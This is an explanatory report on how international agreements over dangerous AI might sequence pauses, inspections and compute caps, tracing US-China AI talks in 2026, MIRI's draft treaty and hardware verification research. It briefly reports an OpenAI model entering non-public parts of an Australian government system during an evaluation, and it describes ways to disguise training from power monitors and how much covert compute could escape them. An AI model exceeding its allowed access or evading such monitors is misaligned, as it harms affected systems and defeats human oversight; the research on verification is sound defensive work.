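# Preconditions and sequencing in international negotiations over dangerous AI capabilities

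## Preconditions, sequencing and the AI talks now under way

An international agreement on dangerous AI capabilities would commit states to limiting what their most advanced AI systems can do or how their companies build them. Dangerous capabilities include carrying out cyberattacks without human help, helping people make weapons, and acting in ways developers cannot stop. No such agreement exists. The United States and China, whose companies build the most capable models, resumed official talks about AI in 2026. The talks have so far produced a forum for discussion and a promise of a warning channel.

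Much of the argument about a possible agreement concerns sequencing, the order in which talks, halts, inspections, limits and rewards should come. Some campaigners want development to stop before talks begin, or as they begin. Others want states to agree on inspections before any limits. A third group wants talks to start immediately, without conditions. A fourth wants one side to build leverage first, so that it can make the other side worse off for refusing or better off for agreeing. Several of these plans can include the same measure at different points, so people who seem to disagree about whether to halt training may disagree only about when.

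### Five places for a demand

A precondition is something one side must do or accept before the other will open talks. An outcome is a commitment that the talks themselves produce. If the other side refuses a precondition, the talks do not start, but if it refuses a proposed outcome, the negotiators can keep talking and offer something in exchange for it, scale it back or drop it.

A state can also make a demand at several points between these two. For example, if the US government wanted China to accept a pause, a temporary stop to the training of more capable AI models, and was willing to stop American companies too, it could ask for the pause at any of five points.

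1. Before talks. The US government announces that it will send negotiators once Chinese companies have stopped training more capable models. China bears the cost of stopping before anyone has made it an offer, and no text fixes how long the stop lasts or what would end it.

2. During talks, as an interim measure. Negotiators meet, and their first piece of business is an interim agreement, a short, limited deal that holds the situation steady while they work on a fuller one. Both countries stop training for, say, six months, with an option to renew. Each gives something up and gets something for it, though whichever side gains more from the stop has a reason to let the talks drag.

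3. At signature. Training continues throughout the negotiation and stops on the day the leaders sign. Ratification may take years after that. The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, the 1969 treaty about how treaties work, obliges a state that has signed to avoid defeating a treaty's object and purpose in the meantime. That is a loose duty. A clause that starts the pause on the day of signature would be a much firmer one.

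4. Before entry into force, the moment a signed treaty becomes binding, often once a set number of states have ratified it. Here the pause is a condition of the treaty's own start. Each country stops, shows inspectors that it has stopped, and only then do the other duties and rewards take hold. A required state that never stops keeps the treaty from binding anyone.

5. In a later stage. The treaty enters into force with modest duties, such as reporting incidents and exchanging test methods. The pause follows on a fixed date, or when some model passes a test that the parties have named. Companies train freely until then, and everyone has to trust that the second stage will arrive.

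The pause could be identical in all five cases, but how much each side knows and has already secured when it has to act would differ. In the first case, China would pause without knowing any of the final terms, while in the fifth it would already have some experience of how the United States keeps its promises. Models keep improving during the wait, though, so a pause that begins three years after the first meeting would stop a different generation of systems from the one that prompted the talks.

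### What the three demands would involve

During a pause, companies would start no training run meant to produce a model more capable than the ones they have. Existing models would remain in use. It is harder to decide what else a pause should cover. Developers improve a model a good deal after its main training run, through further rounds of practice on tasks with checkable answers, so a pause that ignored this would still allow substantial progress. Drafters would also have to decide whether to restrict new data centers, which add capacity for when the pause ends, and research into better training methods, which outsiders can hardly see. Diplomats call this kind of stop a moratorium when a government simply declares it, usually without a treaty. They use the same word for declared halts in nuclear testing.

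Verification is how each party judges whether the others are complying. Some of it needs no permission. Satellites can find a large data center by its buildings, cooling plant and power lines, but they cannot show what the chips inside are computing. Verification access is permission to examine another state's sites, chips, records or models more closely. Inspectors from another party or an international body might count the chips in a building, compare the count with sales records, and read logs of which jobs ran and for how long. The most intrusive access would let them test a model directly by giving it tasks and recording what it can do, preferably without letting them copy its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model.

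That last worry is current. The Straits Times' *AI rivalry hangs over Trump-Xi talks* (2026) reports that in September 2026 the US government accused six Chinese companies of copying American products through distillation, which means training a cheaper model on the output of a stronger one. The Chinese embassy in Washington has called such allegations baseless. Whether or not the allegations are true, American companies that believe them will not readily open their models to Chinese inspectors.

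A capability cap is an agreed ceiling on what AI systems may be able to do, or on a measurable stand-in for it. A cap on the ability itself would count test results. The parties might agree, for instance, that nobody will train a model that can break into a defended computer network unaided in more than a set share of trials. The best-known stand-in is the number of calculations that go into training a model, and a cap in that form is a compute threshold. Engineers usually estimate the number as

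calculations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens,

where the parameters are the adjustable numbers that the model uses on each piece of text, and the tokens are the word fragments in its training data. A model with 10¹² parameters and 2 × 10¹³ tokens takes about 1.2 × 10²⁶ calculations. That is just over the 10²⁶ line in California's law on frontier models, and twelve times the 10²⁵ at which the European Union presumes that a model poses systemic risk. On chips that each sustain 4 × 10¹⁴ calculations a second, roughly what one of Nvidia's H100 processors manages in practice, a company with 50,000 of them would need about ten weeks. A compute threshold therefore turns into things an inspector can count, namely chips and days. It is a much rougher guide to what the finished model can do.

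These demands overlap. A pause amounts to a cap at the present level for a limited time, and neither is much use to a rival that cannot verify it.

### Why states set conditions and why others refuse them

One reason to set a precondition is to test intent. A government that suspects the other of negotiating for show can ask for an act that only a serious party would pay for. Let *c* be the cost of meeting the condition, *B* the value of an agreement to a state that really wants one, and *p* the chance, as that state sees it, that the talks succeed. A state that wants only the appearance of negotiating gets some other benefit *T* from being at the table, such as time or good press. The condition sorts the two kinds of state when

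*T* < *c* < *pB*,

because the serious state then finds the price worth paying and the other does not. If success looks unlikely, *pB* shrinks and the gap closes. Both kinds of state then refuse, and the government that set the condition has learned nothing. An unchecked pause fails in the opposite way. A state that can go on training in secret pays almost nothing to accept, so its acceptance is poor evidence of anything.

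Governments also set preconditions to deny the other side time. Negotiations can take years and models improve within months, so a government that fears its rival will use the talks as cover has some reason to want the rival to stop first. Preconditions can also help answer critics at home. A US president needs two thirds of the Senate for a treaty, and it helps to show a concession won before the first meeting. Unlike the other motives, this one can be served even by a condition that the other side is certain to reject.

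States refuse preconditions partly because the condition is often what they hoped to trade in the talks, and meeting it leaves them with less to bargain with. Meeting one condition may also invite another. A freeze, moreover, rarely burdens both sides equally. China has long resisted formal nuclear discussions with the United States, arguing that its arsenal is far smaller than the American and Russian ones (Renshaw and Hunnicutt, 2026, *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*).

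The argument transfers to AI fairly directly, at least if US officials are right about who is ahead. They typically put Chinese models a few months behind American ones, though a Commerce Department estimate from earlier in 2026 gave one of them, DeepSeek V4 Pro, a lag of roughly eight months. But The Straits Times also reports that industry leaders increasingly describe the two countries as neck and neck. If the officials are right, a pause before talks would hold Chinese developers in second place before China had received anything in return. That objection is much weaker if the two countries are level.

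Suspicion of the other side's motives makes refusal even easier. Asia Times (2026) reports that before the September summit, Chinese state media and commentators held that the Trump administration had sought AI talks because it feared that China was gaining the upper hand. Anyone who believes that will see a call to pause as a request from a worried competitor. American officials have a corresponding reason to decline. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent argued in November that US laboratories must keep their lead as the best defense against "dangerous" Chinese models.

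### Official US-China talks on AI

Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed to start an intergovernmental dialogue on AI when they met in San Francisco in November 2023. Officials held the first round in Geneva in May 2024, according to an account from Fudan University. The two delegations seem to have had different aims. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* describes an American team under the National Security Council and the State Department that treated the talks as a specialized channel for managing risk. Chinese officials appeared to see them more as a pillar of the wider relationship, somewhat like earlier dialogues on climate.

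In Lima on November 16, 2024, Biden and Xi affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Each government included the statement in its own account of the meeting. It was the closest the two had come to a shared limit on AI, but it covers only that decision and provides no way to verify compliance, and neither military was publicly planning to hand the decision to a machine.

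The official dialogue then lapsed. In September 2026, Xiao Qian, a scholar at Tsinghua University, complained that the two leading AI powers had gone more than two years without one. Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, dates the revival to President Donald Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026. On May 19, Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said that Trump and Xi had agreed to hold an intergovernmental dialogue on AI (Xinhua, *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI*, 2026). The announcement did not set an agenda or name any limits.

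The first session took place inside trade talks. On September 20, Vice-Premier He Lifeng met Bessent and the US Trade Representative, Jamieson Greer, in New York, and the two teams discussed AI alongside tariffs, according to Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). China's Commerce Ministry called this the first AI dialogue under the two countries' economic and trade consultation mechanism, Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports. The setting matters for sequencing because a dialogue that shares its negotiators with a tariff dispute is open to linkage, in which progress on one issue is made to depend on another, whether or not anyone intends it. So far neither government has publicly tied the AI talks to a trade concession.

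Trump and Xi met in Washington on September 24, during Xi's state visit, and each government published its own list of results. The two lists agree on most of the substance but name the subject differently. *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, lists AI seventh of eight items. It establishes a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" to exchange views on risks and benefits, sets the next exchange for November 2026, and records an agreement to establish a communication channel for AI incidents. The White House fact sheet, quoted in Yonhap's *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), contains the same two commitments but calls the forum the "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and gives the timing of the next exchange as "by November 2026." The White House also announced that the leaders had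 agreed to use the term "super intelligence" in place of AI. The Chinese list contains no such agreement and uses "AI" throughout. The difference in terms is minor in a text about exchanging views but would matter more in one that had to define which systems a limit covers.

The incident channel is the most concrete item on either list, but its working details are missing. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, immediately pointed out that nobody had explained which incidents would justify using it. Seven weeks later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public explanation of that, of who would staff the channel, or of what a government should do after receiving an alert. The same article relays Christopher LaRoche's warning in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*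 that, without shared criteria, one side could mistake a technical fault for an attack. It also mentions a June 2026 case in which an OpenAI model, during an internal training and evaluation exercise, entered non-public parts of an Australian government system for Medicare statistics. OpenAI reported no evidence that the model had reached records tied to individual patients. Nothing that either government has published would settle whether the United States would be obliged to alert China if a model did the same to a Chinese ministry.

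Trump wanted little regulation. On September 14, amid calls to slow AI development, he said that the country needed only a strong president and dismissed AI executives' requests for regulation as a "hoax." At the Washington summit, he said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

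Expectations for the next meeting, in Shenzhen, were somewhat higher. By late October the two sides were discussing AI cooperation as a possible result of the summit, according to The Star's *US and China race to shape AI agenda ahead of Xi-Trump talks* (2026). In a speech on November 10, Bessent said he expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command. EconoTimes noted that China's public summary did not list those areas.

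Trump and Xi met for about an hour on November 19, on the sidelines of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit and three days after the US Commerce Department moved to tighten its chip export controls. *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026) gives the official Chinese account, in which Xi called on the two countries to coordinate against AI security risks and always keep the technology under human control. In the same account, Trump asked for more cooperation in "farm products, energy and super intelligence." At the wider summit that day, Trump said the United States opposed global regulation that could constrain AI (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026). That position is also relevant to the initiatives of the United Nations and France.

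Bessent gave a fuller version the next day, telling CNBC that the two presidents had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI. If the Chinese government shares that understanding, it goes well beyond the Lima sentence on nuclear weapons. But in the Chinese account, Xi urges human control of AI in general, and there is no mention of an agreement about military decisions. Bessent's wording also shifted during the interview, from "any military decisions" to a rule that no "major military operation" should begin without a human being involved. The second version leaves out much that the first covers, such as small drone strikes. Until the two governments publish a common text, the agreement is best treated as an American description of a conversation.

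Trump and Xi also met the Russian president, Vladimir Putin, in Shenzhen that day. In a joint declaration, published in full in Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), the three leaders promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks but set no date for it. The declaration does not mention AI.

Officials do not appear to have held a dedicated round of the AI dialogue around the summit. Yonhap had taken the September wording to mean the leaders' own meeting, and two days before that meeting EconoTimes could find no separate date for the dialogue. Neither the Chinese account of the Shenzhen meeting nor the report of Bessent's interview mentions a session among officials. The presidents' conversation most likely served as the November exchange.

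By early December 2026, the two governments had agreed to keep talking about AI and to set up a way to warn each other about serious incidents. According to Bessent, they had also agreed to keep humans involved in some military decisions. Their published texts do not slow development, limit what models may do or the computing power behind them, or provide for inspections. They also do not make a pause, access or a cap a condition for meeting. The dialogue opened without preconditions, but it is an exchange of views, and the governments have not yet begun to negotiate limits.

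Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the Group of 20 summit in Miami. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that the tariff truce runs only until January 10, 2027, so trade has the more urgent deadline there. George Chen, a consultant at The Asia Group, told Ng he expected both sides to start with something relatively easy, such as farm goods, to show results and build trust. He counted AI and chip controls among the contentious issues.

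## The case for pausing before or at the start of talks

Supporters of an early pause argue that AI develops faster than governments negotiate. The United States and the Soviet Union negotiated on and off for nine years before they signed the START treaty on strategic nuclear weapons in 1991, while AI models change within months. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) quotes Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, who wrote in June that "policy—and especially legislation—moves very slowly." If talks take as long as they usually do, companies may have trained a dangerous system before any limit is in place.

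### Why a later limit could come too late

The fullest version of the argument comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group whose staff fear that superintelligence, AI much smarter than people at every mental task, would cause human extinction if anyone built it with present methods. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) argue that governments should not wait to pause, because nobody can reliably predict how much training produces a dangerous ability. A government that waits for a clear sign may let training go past that point. Once a dangerous model exists, a ban on training no longer contains it, and inspectors would also have to check what people do with finished models, which is far more intrusive. They add that delay lets chips spread to more places and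 gives states time to build secret data centers.

Better training methods make the delay costlier still. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls about threefold each year. Suppose a cap of *C* calculations is enough to prevent some ability today. After *t* years of unrestricted research, the cap that prevents the same ability is

*C* / 3ᵗ.

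A cap of 10²⁴ calculations would have to drop to about 3.7 × 10²² after three years, and to 10²² after a little more than four. Sixteen H100 processors, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, can perform 10²² calculations in a week. They could be kept in an office, where satellites could not detect them. If negotiations took as long as they did for START, the cap would have to be almost 20,000 times lower than at the start.

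The threefold figure is an average of past progress and could change. Still, this part of the argument applies to every limit stated as a compute threshold, including one meant only to keep models from helping with cyberattacks, so it does not depend on any view about extinction.

People who accept these arguments may still disagree about who should pause and how. Some want one country to stop on its own, some want companies to slow down together, and others want rival states to stop together under the first articles of an agreement.

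### A pause by one country

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled on September 23, 2026, would impose a national pause. According to their summary, it would stop advanced AI development in the United States until a new federal agency is running and has set rules and a procedure for reviewing models. It would also ban superintelligence outright. The definition covers systems that match or exceed human abilities across a broad range of tasks, and systems able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. People who break the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies would face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty."

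As the sponsors describe it, the pause starts without waiting for China and ends when an American regulator is ready, regardless of what China agrees to. The bill would separately make it US policy to seek international agreements and to use tools like export controls to prevent superintelligence elsewhere. American diplomats would therefore arrive at any talks with development already stopped at home, but they could hardly bargain with the pause because they would have no say over when development resumed. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, reported that several current employees of leading AI companies endorsed the bill and that it faced long odds in the Republican-controlled Congress.

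PauseAI (2024), a campaign group, argued in October 2024 that individual countries, above all the United States, can and should pause right away. It concedes that no country will pause for long if others do not, so it also wants a summit to produce a treaty signed by every member of the United Nations. Under the treaty, an agency modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, would approve large training runs. Developers could not train a general model more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, unless they could guarantee its safety. PauseAI counts a model as more powerful if it has more than 10¹² parameters, takes more than 10²⁵ calculations to train, or is likely to exceed GPT-4's abilities.

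Collecting signatures from every UN member would take a long time, which is presumably one reason for the national pauses in the meantime. The ceiling is also outdated, because companies surpassed GPT-4 long ago. A treaty with these numbers would now forbid them to train replacements for models that people use every day, and such a rollback is harder to ask for than a pause at the present level.

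### Slowing by companies, and the calls of September 2026

A company that stops alone can lose customers and investors to its rivals, and Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes an industry in which no laboratory feels able to slow down alone. One remedy is for the companies to negotiate with each other. In a September 4 letter on the New York State Assembly's website (2026), the signers called on all frontier laboratories to immediately set up a "Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework" that outside parties could verify. They cited the slowness of government as their reason, but said they did not intend the framework to replace state, federal or international action.

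Several industry leaders joined the call that month, after a summer in which AI models had broken into outside computer systems during tests. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that a slowdown had made little sense in 2023, because models were then too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling stronger ones, but he now thought an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger. His plan has three steps. First, each company gives outside evaluators the kind of access an employee has, which Anthropic promised to do regardless of what other companies did. Second, companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law hinders this. Third, democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. He added that the steps need not come strictly in that order.

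Sam Altman of OpenAI promised to adopt the first step, and Elon Musk wrote that "Dario is right," according to ABC News' *Anthropic CEO says AI industry needs to slow down for safety* (2026). A few days earlier, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had written that "racing forward at all costs seems absurd" to anyone who understands the stakes, as quoted in Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026).

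Amodei's proposals do not amount to a demand for a pause before talks. He wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress." ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reports that he thought three agreements with rival governments were possible. The easiest would be a ban on a few plainly dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons. Shared testing before release would be harder, and a "speed limit" on AI that improves itself would be the hardest. Betz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition*, reports that Amodei said in December he would support a pause only if it were verifiable and included China.

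The AI workers' petition, "Pacing the Frontier", offers even weaker support for pausing first. More than 1,200 employees of Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta signed it in July 2026. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, describes it as a request that the US government help build the tools to slow development if that ever becomes necessary. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* reports that the text does not call for a stop or a pause. Campaigners can fairly cite the petition as evidence of alarm inside the companies, but not of support for pausing first.

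### The MIRI draft agreement

MIRI's draft treaty sets out a joint pause in fifteen articles. The United States and China are the first members of its Executive Council, which acts only by consensus, and other countries join the coalition over time. An earlier version, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, from If Anyone Builds It, had a council of fifteen states that decided most things by majority vote. Starting with two countries makes the opening negotiation much simpler. It also lets each country veto surprise inspections, including inspections of suspected sites on its own soil. Each would still run its own intelligence effort, and inspectors from both would be present at sites doing medium-sized training runs.

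The limits depend on the number of calculations in a training run.

| Training run | Rule in the draft |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² calculations | No approval or monitoring |
| Between 10²² and 10²⁴ | Advance report with code and data, written approval from US and Chinese inspectors on site, approved techniques only |
| Above 10²⁴ | Banned |
| Further training of a model that predates the agreement, above 10²³ | Banned |

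The upper threshold is 10²⁴ operations, a hundredth of the 10²⁶ in California's law. It was low even when Scher and colleagues chose it, since training DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from the end of 2024, took about 3 × 10²⁴. People could go on using existing models, but companies could not train new ones at the same scale. The draft also bans research that would make general models markedly more capable or cheaper to train, because developers could use better methods to get around a cap on computation alone.

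To enforce the cap, governments have to know where the chips are. Any cluster with more computing power than sixteen H100s must go into a declared facility within 120 days of the agreement's entry into force. Each government submits a register of its clusters, updates it every 90 days, and gives two weeks' notice before moving chips. Monitors follow new chips from the factory to the data center. An appendix gives a more detailed timetable, starting with the largest clusters. Authorities are to be monitoring clusters above 10,000 chips on the first day, those above 1,000 by day 10, and those above 100 by day 100. The timetable allows two years for the smallest clusters, which is hard to reconcile with the 120 days in the main text.

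The deadlines roughly match the time the smallest cluster in each size band would need to reach the banned level, which is about 12 days for 1,000 H100s, 117 days for 100, and two years for 16. Larger clusters in the same band could finish a banned run before their deadline. For example, a hidden cluster of 500 H100s would need about 23 days, but the authorities have until day 100 to find it. A site with 100,000 H100s could reach the banned level in under three hours, so inspectors would have to be in place almost as soon as the agreement took effect.

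States that stay out get no AI chips or chipmaking equipment, except by special permission. If a non-member or a cheating member works toward superintelligence, members can impose sanctions and then take what the draft calls Protective Actions. These include sabotage by hacking, seizure of chips and, as a last resort, military strikes on data centers. Other members agree not to retaliate. A member may withdraw with twelve months' notice, but it must first hand over or disable its large chip clusters, and it can still be targeted afterward. A government that doubted the danger would have good reason to stay out of such a treaty, though it would then be exposed to the same sanctions and strikes.

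The agreement has no end date, and Scher and colleagues think the halt might last decades. They suggest conditions for lifting it, including a research field with a years-long record of making AI do what people intend, but leave the details open. Since amendments need consensus, neither founding member could relax the rules alone.

Though severe, the draft places its pause at entry into force, among the five possible places for a demand, so no one has to stop before talks. The training ban applies at once, but the full inventory of chips comes later, so for the first few months each side would rely partly on trust and its own spies. Scher and colleagues call their numbers best guesses, and they defer the definition of an AI chip and many of the monitoring methods to annexes. In an emergency, the head of the technical body can change the thresholds for thirty days, after which the council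 must approve the change.

They also sketch a gradual route to the agreement, as a hypothetical scenario rather than a recommendation. Washington and Beijing would first issue a joint declaration, then open secure channels and exchange information about their most consequential systems. They would negotiate limits only in the third stage, and the halt would come in the fourth. The incident channel that Trump and Xi agreed on in September 2026 would fit in the second stage. The earlier version of the text advised against starting with smaller steps, on the grounds that the situation was already out of hand.

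That warning has since gained some force. When Scher and colleagues wrote, they judged that existing models were not obviously capable enough to speed up the creation of superintelligence, which made a cap on training look sufficient. Amodei wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that by June 2026 models were writing most of the code at major AI companies, and in September he attributed the recent acceleration mainly to AI's ability to build its successors. If he is right, a halt to large training runs would no longer be enough. Inspectors would also need to know what existing models were working on, and Scher and colleagues were unsure whether anyone could check that.

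### The bargaining-chip objection

Critics of stopping first say that it gives away a bargaining chip, the usual reason for refusing a precondition. If American companies halted before talks, Chinese companies could also use the time to catch up. Scher and colleagues estimate the American lead at about six months. If Chinese companies kept improving at the same pace, a three-month pause would use up about half of that lead, and a six-month pause would use up all of it.

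The objection that pausing gives up bargaining leverage is strongest against an open-ended national pause. A country that pauses keeps its chips and engineers, so it can still threaten to resume, and if the pause is short and has a fixed end, it can also offer to extend it. But the threat to resume weakens each month, and the rival may keep going, as the United States did with its nuclear tests after the Soviet Union halted its own in 1985.

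MIRI's researchers acknowledge that if only cautious actors stop, others will continue toward superintelligence, so they want a joint halt. PauseAI concedes the same about long pauses. Amodei answers that slowing from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" gives up little strategic advantage. That is plausible if both sides slow down, but much less so if only one does.

MIRI replies, more radically, that the lead is not worth protecting. If the winner of the race builds a system that nobody can control, a six-month lead only means reaching the disaster first. A government that believed this would lose nothing by stopping. But Scher and colleagues acknowledge that in mid-2025 neither Washington nor Beijing was worried enough to agree to a halt, and Bessent was still defending the American lead in November 2026. A government that does not share the belief will see an early pause as a loss.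 If both governments came to believe it, they could probably agree quickly on a joint halt, and neither would need to go first. Scher and colleagues want a text ready for that moment, so that leaders who become alarmed do not have to spend nine years writing one.

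## The case for verification before any limit

If two rival countries agree to stop training more capable models, each is safe only if the other really stops. Neither can confirm this from the other's public products, because a government or company can train and use a model in secret. Advocates of verification first therefore conclude that the means of checking must exist, or at least be agreed on, before anyone stops. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) points out that a state which holds back alone may fall behind and still face the dangers of its rival's systems. US Vice President JD Vance had the same worry. When an interviewer asked him in 2025 about pausing dangerous AI development, he answered that he did not know, because China might carry on (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026, *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted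 Processors*).

How good do the checks have to be? Let *G* be what a state gains by cheating unnoticed, *L* what it loses if others catch it in time to respond, and *d* the chance that they do. Cheating does not pay as long as

*d* > *G* / (*G* + *L*).

To deter a state that would gain four times as much from a secret lead in AI as it would lose from the penalty for cheating, the other parties need a better than 80 percent chance of catching it. Weaker checks would be enough if the penalty were heavier, but a state that expects a decisive advantage from cheating will be very hard to deter.

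### Amodei's condition

On December 6, 2026, Dario Amodei wrote on X that neither Anthropic nor the American AI industry should pause alone, but that he would support a "truly global, verifiable pause that included China." He thought the chances were "very low," particularly of sustaining a pause for long, "but we should try" (quoted in International Business Times, *Top AI Companies Keep Urging Caution With Its Development*, 2026).

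Amodei's condition applies to the pause itself. He did not ask for working checks before diplomats meet, and it is hard to see how anyone could try for a global pause without talking first.

He considered a looser global slowdown more realistic, in which export controls, action against distillation and better security at laboratories would slow China enough for democracies to slow down too. China would also hold itself back somewhat, because AI threatens the Communist Party's control. The two sides would negotiate only a few things, such as incident hotlines and a ban on the most horrific military uses. Hardly any of this requires inspectors in a data center. The Express Tribune's *Anthropic CEO says US should only pause AI development if China does* (2026) reports that, the week before, Anthropic had announced a 14-day wait before it uses a new model to help build the next one. That wait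 does not require inspectors either.

### Finding the chips

Most plans for verifying compliance with limits on AI, including the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, start with chips because inspectors can count them. Code and data are harder to track because anyone can copy them.

New chips are the easier ones to track. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) note in *How to Catch a GPU* that one company, ASML, makes all the machines that print the most advanced circuits, that three companies make the fast memory that AI chips need, and that TSMC of Taiwan manufactures almost all advanced processors. With so few factories to watch, monitors could follow each new chip to the data center that installs it.

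The chips already in use are harder to account for. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a count by the research group Epoch AI, which traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Of the other 4.5 million, Epoch could place 1.12 million in China without naming an owner. Further work could probably trace many of the rest, but Koopmanschap and Barten think about a million might remain unaccounted for. Outside computers could also estimate a chip's location from how long a signal takes to travel to it and back. But according to MIRI's *Summary* (2026), a skilled attacker could extract the secret key that identifies a chip and use it to fake the chip's reply.

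Next, each government declares its large data centers and the others look for sites missing from the list. Satellites are good at finding big sites. A data center with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling towers or large chillers that are unusual for a building of its size. In one test, a program that searched satellite images found every data center above 10 megawatts but missed all four of the smaller ones. A site with 1,000 chips has the same cooling equipment as a hospital or a supermarket, and 100 chips fit in a 12-meter shipping container.

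Those figures depend on no state trying to hide chips. If one does, Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out secret sites with 10,000 to 100,000 chips, though they think the upper end would be difficult. At 4 × 10¹⁴ calculations a second per chip, 100,000 H100s could complete a training run of 10²⁶ calculations in about a month, and 10,000 could do it in nine or ten months. Finding hidden sites is therefore the weakest part of the scheme, and it matters most because, as Baker and colleagues observe, a cheat will choose the route with the lowest chance of discovery.

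### Checking what the chips do

The chips that train a model can also run a finished one, so a complete count of chips does not show whether anyone is breaking a limit on training. Inspectors need a record of what the chips did, and they cannot simply trust the operator's own logs.

Cankaya and colleagues designed a device that would record everything entering or leaving a data center over its network. The device turns each piece of data into a hash, a short string that identifies the data without revealing it. The auditor keeps the hashes and the operator keeps the data. Later the auditor picks some hashes at random, and the operator has to send the matching data to a secure facility, which checks it without showing it to the auditor. If the operator has misreported a fraction *f* of its records, *k* random checks will expose at least one of them with probability

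1 − (1 − *f*)ᵏ.

With 3,200 checks, an auditor has a 96 percent chance of exposing an operator who misreports one record in a thousand. Optical splitters let the operator see everything the auditor receives, so neither side has to trust a processor made by the other. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a small team could build a demonstration device in a few months. The device would make it hard to get the results of a forbidden training run out of the building unnoticed, but it would not stop the run itself. It relies on guards or cameras to ensure that data has no other way out.

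Sensors on the power supply could detect the training itself. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a probe around the power cable of a single Nvidia H200 and made 930 five-second recordings as the chip trained models, ran them or did unrelated work. Their software distinguished the three activities with 97 percent accuracy on previously unseen models. They then disguised training as ordinary use in four ways. An improved detector caught three of the disguises at least 99 percent of the time. It caught the fourth only 48 to 88 percent of the time, until an extra rule raised that to at least 98 percent. The disguises also slowed training by 28 to 69 percent, which would hinder a cheat even if they went undetected.

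Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, gave a detector only recordings of permitted work and had it flag anything that looked different. It flagged at least 99.9 percent of the five-second windows that contained forbidden training. As a continuous monitor, it detected all 188 hidden training sessions, with a median delay of three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours. Its weak point is that if the operator corrupts the recordings of permitted work, it can miss hidden training without any sign that something is wrong.

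Each experiment used a single chip, while the largest data centers have 100,000 or more. One false alarm is too few to give a reliable rate, but if the observed rate held, 100,000 monitors would produce more than 11,000 false alarms an hour. Inspectors could perhaps ignore isolated alarms, since a large training run uses thousands of chips at once, but neither experiment tested this.

Power readings are much worse at showing how much computation took place. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, worked out the most that an operator could hide from a perfect power meter. The energy available for hidden work sets the limit:

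*H* = [(*a* − *b*) × *D* + *E*] / *h*.

Here *H* is the number of hidden calculations and *D* the number of declared ones. A declared calculation uses between *b* and *a* units of energy. *E* is the uncertainty about cooling and idle power, and *h* is the least energy that a hidden calculation needs. The hidden work must also fit into the time that the declared work leaves free. With measurements from Nvidia A100 chips, the worst-case limit on hidden work was 116 percent of the machine's capacity, which can exceed 100 percent because hidden work may use a faster number format than the declared work. A schedule built to match the expected energy use could hide work equal to at least 41 percent of capacity.

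The limit fell to 5.9 percent when the inspectors could also re-run the declared work under known settings and impose other restrictions. If that share held for a site with 100,000 chips, the site could still hide work equal to the full output of up to 5,900 of them. This is a more cautious standard than the detection rates from the other experiments because it covers anything the hardware could do, not only the disguises those experiments tested.

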